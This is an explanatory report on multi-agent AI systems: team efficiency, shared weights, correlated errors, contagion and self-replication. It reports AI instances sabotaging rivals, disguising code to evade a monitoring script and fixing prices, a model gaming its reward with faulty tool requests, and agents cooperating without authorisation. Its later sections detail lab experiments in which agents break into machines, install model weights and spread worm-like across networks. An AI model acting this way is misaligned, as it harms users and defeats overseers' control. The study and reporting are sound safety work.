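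Teams did badly on the Minecraft tasks because the tasks were short and their steps had to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall, which took three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Single agents scored 57% on these tasks, compared with 17% for independent teams.

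The teams also did more work than a single agent. The overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. Part of the reason is that a single agent has the whole history in one place, while team members have to summarise what they know for each other and lose some of it.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. On the office tasks, however, single agents scored 63% and decentralised teams still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. The results for software bugs and command-line tasks are less certain because they tested each combination on only 20 problems.

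The teams in the study failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The study still supports having someone check results before combining them, but the benefit is much smaller than the larger figures suggest.

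### Is it the team or the tokens?

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget, so they tested whether dividing a fixed amount of work helps. An owner who adds agents usually increases the budget too. Anthropic did this in the research system it described in June 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned a search and started several sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel and reported back. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, and sub-agents could easily divide that work by company.

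The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Some later papers mistakenly treat 15 as the ratio between a team and a single agent. On a public test of web research, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's gain may therefore come from using more tokens, which a team can do quickly.

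A team can also hold more text in context than a single agent can. If a lead agent starts 100 sub-agents with context windows of 200,000 tokens each, they can read up to 20 million tokens in total. A single agent would have to summarise its history repeatedly to read as much. Each sub-agent sends back only a short report, so the lead agent's own window fills up slowly. But the lead agent cannot notice a connection between two documents if neither report mentions it.

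Anthropic judged its system worthwhile for valuable questions that divide into many independent searches. It considered most coding tasks a worse fit because fewer of their parts can run in parallel.

### Training a model to delegate

Designers can decide in advance how a team of agents divides its work, or they can train a model to decide, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5. According to the company's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls in one task and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

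The training changed only the main agent, called the orchestrator. The sub-agents ran on earlier, fixed versions of the model. If both had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell which of them deserved credit for a good result, since a team can succeed although one member made a mistake. The orchestrator learned by trial and error, and its reward had three parts:

*reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents started) + λ₂ × (sub-agents' tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)*

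The first part rewarded the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself and training didn't test whether delegating would help. That reward also encouraged it to start useless sub-agents, so the second part rewarded sub-tasks that sub-agents completed. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fell to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

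Moonshot tested the swarm on broad searches, where the answer is a long list of items. It reports that the F1 score rose from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0% for the swarm. F1 combines the share of the correct items that a system finds with the share of its listed items that are correct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published enough about the training for others to reproduce it.

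A speed-up of 4.5 times is small for a hundred sub-agents. If all 100 had worked on the task, Amdahl's law would imply that 79% of the work could be divided among them. The swarm probably used fewer for most tasks, and some sub-agents would have finished long before the slowest.

*SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents ran at the same time on average and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. The number of sub-agents running is therefore a poor measure of how well a swarm works. It can rise because the orchestrator has divided the job well, or because several sub-agents are doing the same thing.

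### Large projects

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. Eight people can form 28 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Instances of one AI model need less training because they start with the same skills, but each still has to learn about the project. A lead agent reduces the number of connections to one per sub-agent, but it has to read everything they report.

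*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of agents that build web applications. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents and then rose, while the total kept rising. Tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency, since adding an agent that did nothing would lower it. The rise beyond eight is more informative, because agents used more tokens on average even though there were more of them to share the work.

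In April 2026, Anthropic had nine agents work in parallel on an open-ended research problem in AI safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. Their task was to close a performance gap, and they closed 97% of it. Two human researchers who had a week closed 23%.

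The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, and the computing cost $18,000. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many working hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent gets more done in an hour than a researcher. But it shows that the owner of a model can buy 800 hours of research within four days for $22.50 an hour. To get as many hours from people in the same time, the owner would have to find about 25 researchers who were free and already knew the problem.

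In 2026, agents also ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days using about 50 workflows. Porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system. Like Carlini's compiler, a port suits a large team of agents, because the old program shows what each part of the new one has to do and its tests can check the parts separately. There was no single-agent run for comparison, so it is unclear how much time the parallel work saved. A team designing a new program would first have to agree on what its parts were, and extra agents would have little to do until then.

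## Do agents built on the same model act together, and do they fail together?

A company that puts a hundred agents on a project often starts them all from one set of weights. Bostrom argued in 2014 that such a group would have an advantage over any human organisation. People in a large group never want exactly the same things, and organisations lose a lot of effort to the resulting conflicts. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid them.

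Sotala uses an argument from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why people often fail to act together. Suppose a thousand firms would each gain $1,000 from a new law, and lobbying for it costs $50,000. Together they would gain $950,000 after paying for the lobbying. But no firm wants to pay, since it benefits from the law anyway if the others do. Copies of an AI without any self-interest would pay. Sotala imagines that a copy might even accept deletion as long as other copies survived. He also expects copies to misunderstand each other less than people do, because they would connect the same words with the same concepts.

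Bostrom's definition contains two conditions, identical programs and a common goal. Today's agents often meet the first without meeting the second.

### Learning by averaging weights

Bostrom also expected copies to pool their memories. A billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes a way to do this with neural networks. Thousands of identical networks each study different data and work out how to change their weights. They then all make the average change:

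*new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) ÷ n*

Suppose a weight is 0.500 and three copies, each working from its own data, compute changes of +0.004, +0.001 and −0.002. The average is +0.001, so all three set the weight to 0.501. After doing this for every weight, each copy has learned something from data that only the others saw.

The method needs networks that start out identical, because a given weight must serve the same function in each. Two models that learned French from different random starting points may speak it equally well, but averaging their weights would probably produce a model that doesn't work. Brains have the same problem. Hinton says people therefore have to learn from each other by imitation, and that this is slow.

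In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, published by CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. At the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a person would need about 3,200 years to express that much, while a data-centre link running at 100 gigabits a second carries it in ten seconds.

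The comparison exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other. A page of 500 words contains about 2,500 bits, at five letters a word and one bit a letter. If a thousand copies each read a different page, they can learn at most 2.5 million bits from the text, however many bits they exchange afterwards. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton later claimed that digital networks share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people. That is easier to defend as a claim about the speed of the connection.

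Developers already use this method in training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups average their changes to the model before the next step. Developers rarely use the method once the agents are at work.

### What working agents share

Companies usually freeze a leading model's weights when they release it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Changing the weights to store new facts can erase old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and would also let malicious users teach the model bad behaviour.

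Suppose one of a thousand instances of a model finds that a column labelled "total" in a customer's database leaves out tax. The other 999 will assume that the column includes tax unless the first writes down what it found where they will read it. Agents therefore share knowledge much as office workers do, through files and messages.

Copies of the same model can be bad at combining what each of them knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four instances had to choose between two options, such as two job applicants. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. A single instance with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36%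 of the time, which is worse than chance. Human groups make the same mistake, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. The groups of agents had every fact they needed, but they lacked the habit of raising facts that only one member knew.

Several projects in 2026 went further and changed the weights of agents in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping a record of past attempts. A model with nine billion weights attempted 109 tasks in four settings, including a software project and a database. It succeeded on 28.8% of tasks without memory and on 49.4% with past attempts in its context window. Updating the weights as well raised the figure to 51.6%.

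Most of the gain came from text. With past attempts to draw on, the agent didn't have to look things up again, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. One kind of weight update partly restored those checks. Each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, so the experiment gives little idea of what weight updates could add over months.

The coding company Cursor does something closer to what Hinton describes, on a commercial scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights of its Composer model, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Sessions from all users update one set of weights, so every new instance starts with what the model learned from them. The measured gains were small. For example, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users'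 code rose by 2.28%.

The model also learned bad habits this way, and in a system like this they reach every user as quickly as improvements do. For example, Cursor had been leaving faulty tool requests out of the training data, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a faulty request whenever it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

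An instance's goal comes from its instructions as well as its weights. For example, a buyer and a seller can both use Claude, and each will want it to negotiate a better price for them.

Anthropic tested what happens when agents are given conflicting instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It gave three instances of one model four hours to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each instance had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the program was on a fourth. At first, none of the instances knew about the others.

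In tests of several Claude models, instances soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as someone else's. Some of the malicious code copied itself. An instance of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would ignore it.

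Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those one instance first locked the others out and then restored their access. Instances that made peace often apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

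In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. The Rust instance looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up the work their users had asked for. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but a user who wanted the program in Go didn't get it and had no say in the decision.

These results are strong evidence that identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, but weaker evidence against the more worrying version of Bostrom's idea, in which training gives every copy the same hidden goal and the copies work together to pursue it when they can. Nothing in this test would have helped the three instances achieve such a goal. Testing for one would require a situation in which the instances could gain something that none of their users wanted.

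### When copies cooperate

Copies that share an assignment can work together well. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 instances wrote his compiler in a shared codebase. Anthropic also had 45 instances search 15 software projects for security holes. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Some built tools for the group, and some specialised in one type of hole.

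The group found 266 holes using 27 million tokens. Instances that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million, which is a third as many per token. But the separate instances had to search particular folders, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within those folders. Only 12 holes turned up in both searches, so running both was useful.

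Building something together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 instances to write a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the instances' changes to the code often conflicted, and many never became part of the game. Instances of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only instances of Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad. The instances had the same goal in every version of the experiment, so the differences came from how well each model coordinated.

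Copies may also cooperate in ways that their owners' customers would dislike or that nobody authorised. OpenAI's agents, for example, cooperated without authorisation on their own message board during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight instances sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. Normally, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the instances had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

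The agreement served each instance's own instructions, and human sellers fix prices for the same reason, so this isn't clear evidence for a copy clan. Anthropic did not report a comparison with groups that mixed different companies' models, which would show whether copies collude more easily.

Theorists have given a reason to expect agents built on the same model to act together. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But a player who is certain the other will make the same choice can only get 3 or 1, so she should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in the 1980s and called such reasoning superrational.

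Anthropic's instances played a repeated version in which they could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy, as the argument assumes, but that strategy led them all to defect at the same time, and their scores collapsed.

### Making the same choice

Instances often make identical choices without being asked to coordinate. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 instances gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of instances to build anything impressive, over half built either a compiler that could compile itself or a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

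Shared habits do harm when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had model instances submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and the instances wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Repeated requests were a reasonable way for one instance to reach the front of the queue, but they stopped working when every instance sent them.

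Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they have different histories and run on different companies' models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Ten copies, but little more than one opinion

Suppose three agents review the same code, and each has a 10% chance of missing a security hole. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If they always miss the same holes, the chance is still one in ten. In general, if each of *n* agents has probability *p* of making an error, the chance that they all make it is *pⁿ* when their errors are independent and *p* when they always err together.

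Real agents fall somewhere in between. The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. If both have the same error rate *p*:

*chance that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among ten instances of a small Llama model. The instances bet on the answers to two-choice questions, and the resulting market price served as the group's answer. The correlation was about 0.70. One instance was wrong on about 30% of questions, so with that correlation two would both be wrong on about 24%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

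The correlation also limits what a larger group can add. Averaging *N* independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of random error, by *N*. With correlated errors, averaging divides it only by the effective number of agents:

*effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

Ten agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. A million would be equivalent to only about 1.43, because the formula's upper limit is 1 ÷ ρ. In the experiment, groups of 5 to 40 instances answered 66% to 70% of questions correctly, no better than a single instance.

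Much of the correlation came from training a model to give the answers that people prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with eight billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in its 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so a developer who skipped this training to reduce the correlation would lose that improvement.

Giving the ten instances different roles, such as sceptic or statistician, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing models from different developers lowered it to about 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

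These figures may be too high for other kinds of work, because the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which can mislead every copy in the same way. Agents that review code can also run it, and a failed test may expose a mistake they would otherwise share.

### Different models fail together too

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three developers may therefore get less variety than she expects.

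They also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003).

Some of the errors that agents share come from the task, and human programmers would make them too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different models, harnesses and programming languages. They found the same pattern and traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

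| What the researchers counted | Result | Expected with independent choices or errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, both wrong, giving the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% |
| Applicants that all 20 firms turned down | About 20% | 0.3% |
| Inputs, out of a million, on which at least two of the 48 programs failed | 429 | 115 |

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups didn't fail at all.

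Majority voting did not help in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where 15 models answered legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The two studies differ because even when two programs in a group of three share a bug, they usually fail on only a few inputs, whereas models that share a legal misconception can outvote the others every time the subject comes up.

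Shared errors also weaken checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that writes, reviews and tests a program will tend to miss the same faults at every stage. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

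### How bad instructions spread

One way a harmful instruction can affect many agents is through what *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes as a common shock. If a text gets one instance to ignore its rules, the same text will probably work on every other instance that receives it. A faulty model update does similar damage without an attacker.

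Agents can also fail together through contagion, when one agent reads a malicious message and includes it in its own output, which the next agent reads. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and exchanged images. They put one manipulated image in one agent's memory, and it spread until almost all the agents were producing harmful output. Every agent ran the same early model with weak safeguards, so the experiment shows more about how contagion works than about how likely it is with current models.

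As with a disease, how far the message spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to on average. If the average is 0.8, an outbreak starting from one agent reaches about five in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)) and dies out. If it is 2, more than 2,000 agents have the message after ten rounds. Companies can lower the average by limiting which agents can message each other and by mixing models, since a message that works on one model may fail on another.

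Mixing models is only a partial solution. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that agents with different models can still create a common risk if they react to each other. An example is traders who sell because others are selling.

Ordinary mistakes also spread between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents often accept another agent's output without checking it, and that agents on the same model are less able to spot each other's errors. Anthropic tested this kind of trust by giving an instance overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied about things like the speed of a route. The instance could catch the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, the share of correct choices fell to 62% for Sonnet models but stayed close to 85% for Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better, which should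 make false reports harder to pass on.

### One test and one repair for every instance

Running agents on the same model spreads its faults to all of them, but it also makes those faults easier to find and fix. A developer who corrects the model's weights corrects every instance that starts from them, whereas a manager whose thousand employees have learned a dangerous shortcut has to retrain each one, and some will forget. Each incident also helps predict what other instances would do in the same situation.

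Testing also benefits, because all instances of a model have the same weights as the one the developer tested. But a test covers only situations like those it included. If a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a million sessions with customers would produce about a hundred cases. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment, which required three agents.

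Attackers also benefit when many agents run on the same model. They can buy access to the model, practise on it until an attack works, and then use that attack on other people's agents. The developer has the advantage only if it can repair the model faster than attackers can reuse the attack. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies that others have downloaded.

Updating weights during use would weaken these benefits. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that test reports and safety reviews refer to one exact set of weights, and treats the loss of this certification as the main drawback of letting a model keep learning. Cursor handles this by testing each new version before release and then giving everyone the same one. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that updates an agent's weights from its own work. If each customer's agent learned separately, customers would soon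 have slightly different models, and a test of one would be weaker evidence about the rest. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that companies will first rely on stored notes and revised instructions, because people can read and undo them.

### Which one is the agent?

People who say that "the agent" sabotaged a project might mean an instance, the weights behind it or the whole group. Anthropic's experiment could therefore be described as three agents fighting each other or as one agent fighting itself. What the owner should do depends on which meaning applies. Ending the session of the instance that did the damage stops it but leaves the cause in place, because the next instance starts with the same weights and may get the same instructions. Changing the weights affects every other user of the model, including those whose instances did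 nothing wrong.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic chose a smaller unit than any of these. It defined misalignment, roughly the pursuit of aims the developer would reject, as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". By this definition, the same weights can be misaligned in one conversation and not in another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly approves of the definition, but he criticises the report for treating misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as much less dangerous. Tests would find nothing if a model behaved badly only when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

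An investigator can often locate a fault by experiment, which is impossible with a human suspect. She can restart the same weights with the same history, change one thing and run the case a hundred times. If the sabotage stops when each instance is told that its rivals are following their own users' orders, better instructions would have prevented it. If it continues, the weights need fixing. These tests are possible only if somebody kept the history and the exact version of the weights.

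Price-fixing is harder to judge because courts generally look for an agreement between separate businesses. If two shops use instances of the same model, and both instances settle on the same high price after reading public listings, the owners may never have agreed to anything. If the instances count as separate agents, they have acted like two managers who watch each other's prices, which is often legal. But if the agent is the model's weights, both shops have let the same adviser set their prices, and a court might ask what each owner knew about the other's arrangement.

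## Can an agent spread across a network beyond its owner's reach?

In laboratory tests, agents have broken into other machines and installed working copies of a model, and some of those copies have done the same. The researchers had told the agents to spread and made the machines easy to break into. No published experiment shows an agent spreading against ordinary defences on the open internet, or surviving there for months. The UK's AI Security Institute wants early warning of this ability because the damage could be especially hard to reverse. It thinks the consequences could range from a persistent spam program to costly cyberattacks.

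### What counts as a copy

An agent can act on many machines without replicating, because everything it does there may still depend on one copy of the weights.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) define self-replication strictly in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The new copy must keep running if somebody switches off the original, and must be able to do everything the original can, including replicate. An agent that runs on a closed model can't meet this definition by copying its harness, because the harness still has to call the developer's servers. The Fudan University team therefore tested mainly open-weight models.

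Black, Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute divide the job into four stages:

- Obtaining resources, such as money, an account with a cloud company or control of somebody else's machine.
- Obtaining the weights, by downloading an open-weight model or getting a closed model's files out of its developer's servers.
- Running the model on the new machine, which means installing software, loading the weights and starting a harness.
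- Staying there for a long time, despite restarts, unpaid bills and people who want the agent gone.

An agent has to get through all four stages. With an 80% chance at each, it would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Early studies tested the necessary skills separately. In 2023, the organisation that later became METR published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adjust to changing circumstances. The researchers gave twelve tasks to four simple agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

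Two years later, Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat yet, although the models could do many parts of the job and were improving quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An agent needs to succeed in only 7% of attempts to reach that threshold (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also didn't require any agent to do the whole job in one run.

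### Setting up a copy when access is free

Pan and colleagues did test a complete run, but they gave the agent access to the second machine. They told the agent to replicate but not how, so it had to work out which software was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and the harness were both running on the new machine and answering requests. Each of 32 AI systems had ten trials, and 11 of the systems succeeded at least once.

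Larger models generally did better. One with 14 billion weights succeeded in 10% of its trials and one with 123 billion in 70%, though Air and colleagues note that a model with 32 billion also reached 70%. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in an earlier study by the same group, two models with about 70 billion weights succeeded in 50% and 90% of ten trials. When blocked, some agents shut down other programs or restarted the machine.

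OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could do only a few of the important parts of replication. Pan and colleagues treat their result as evidence against this, but their test was easier. Setting up a model on a machine one can already log in to is routine work for a system administrator, who copies the files, installs what is missing and reads the error messages. The Fudan study shows that this stage is no longer much of an obstacle. It provides little evidence about whether a model can obtain a machine or keep it.

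Anthropic tested the same stage on less familiar hardware in its study of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. In another experiment, described in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, instances of the small model Qwen3.5-9B left notes for later copies. The success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth.

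The weights stayed the same, so all the improvement came from text. Digital Trends compares this to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms, but a new copy of an agent can start with everything its parent wrote down, including any mistakes. The 84% applies only to getting a model running, which is one part of the full cycle.

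### Getting in without help

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step the Fudan study had left out. They told agents to break into a named machine and install a model, a harness and a copy of their instructions. Each machine had one planted weakness, no further defences and GPUs powerful enough to run the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The table shows the results against the first machine. Some models refused the task in many runs, and Palisade leaves those runs out of its main figures.

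| Model | Weights it installed | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
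| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The best result therefore rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. The gain came mostly from transferring the weights and getting the model to run, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4 nearly always got into the machine and found the weights it was supposed to install, but transferred them in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but usually failed to get the model to answer, while Opus 4.6 could do both.

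The Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers. A copy that Opus 4.6 sets up therefore has only Qwen's abilities, and it succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could continue the chain. When the attack came from a machine that an agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. In another experiment, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and prompted Qwen3.6-27B once on the first. It copied itself to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. At a 33% success rate per machine, an agent would complete three steps in a row about 4% of the time, so this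 single run shows only that such a chain is possible.

The agents in these tests knew the name of their next target. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made an agent find its own targets on a closed network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices. The researchers had planted a common weakness in each. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms do this without AI. In 2017, WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days, but it relied on a flaw that could have been repaired months earlier. Guan and colleagues' worm uses a language model to work out a different approach for each machine, so repairing one flaw does not stop it.

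The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on a network of 33 machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The paper states that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3 on average).

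The worm's model was small enough to run on one GPU. Guan and colleagues think such models, which earlier studies had dismissed as too weak for this work, could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge. They built a harness that supplied this knowledge when needed, kept track of discoveries and divided each decision among several model calls. Much of the worm's success is therefore due to the people who designed the harness. Air and colleagues, by comparison, used general-purpose harnesses such as Codex CLI for the open-weight models.

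Most devices on an ordinary network cannot run a language model. On a machine without a suitable GPU, the worm installed only its harness, which sent prompts to a captured machine that had one. Many of the 20.4 copies may therefore have depended on a few sets of weights. Under the Fudan definition, a harness that stops working when another machine goes offline isn't a separate copy.

### Televisions instead of data centres

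Worms have long spread through cheap household devices, which are numerous and often poorly protected. Anthropic therefore tested whether such devices could run a language model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the company connected 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, so each ran a small part of it.

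It worked, producing 0.39 tokens a second. That is about 18 words a minute, roughly a seventh of the speed of an expert typist, or about 34,000 tokens a day. All 15 boxes also have to stay on, unless the agent stores spare copies of each part. If each box is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on at once only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

Even a very large number of boxes would make a weak computer. If an agent took over 350,000 of them, as many machines as the largest network of hijacked computers in Sotala's 2012 estimate, they would form about 23,000 groups. Together, the groups would generate 9,100 tokens a second, about as much as six of the two-GPU servers that Luo and colleagues tested with a model of similar size. If every box could work on a different conversation at the same time, the total might be 15 times as high, equal to about 90 servers. The agent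 would gain little thinking power from such a network, but it would benefit because nobody could turn off all the boxes at once.

Anthropic tested replication separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. It started a worm on one and instructed the worm to find the others, copy itself and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do only individual steps.

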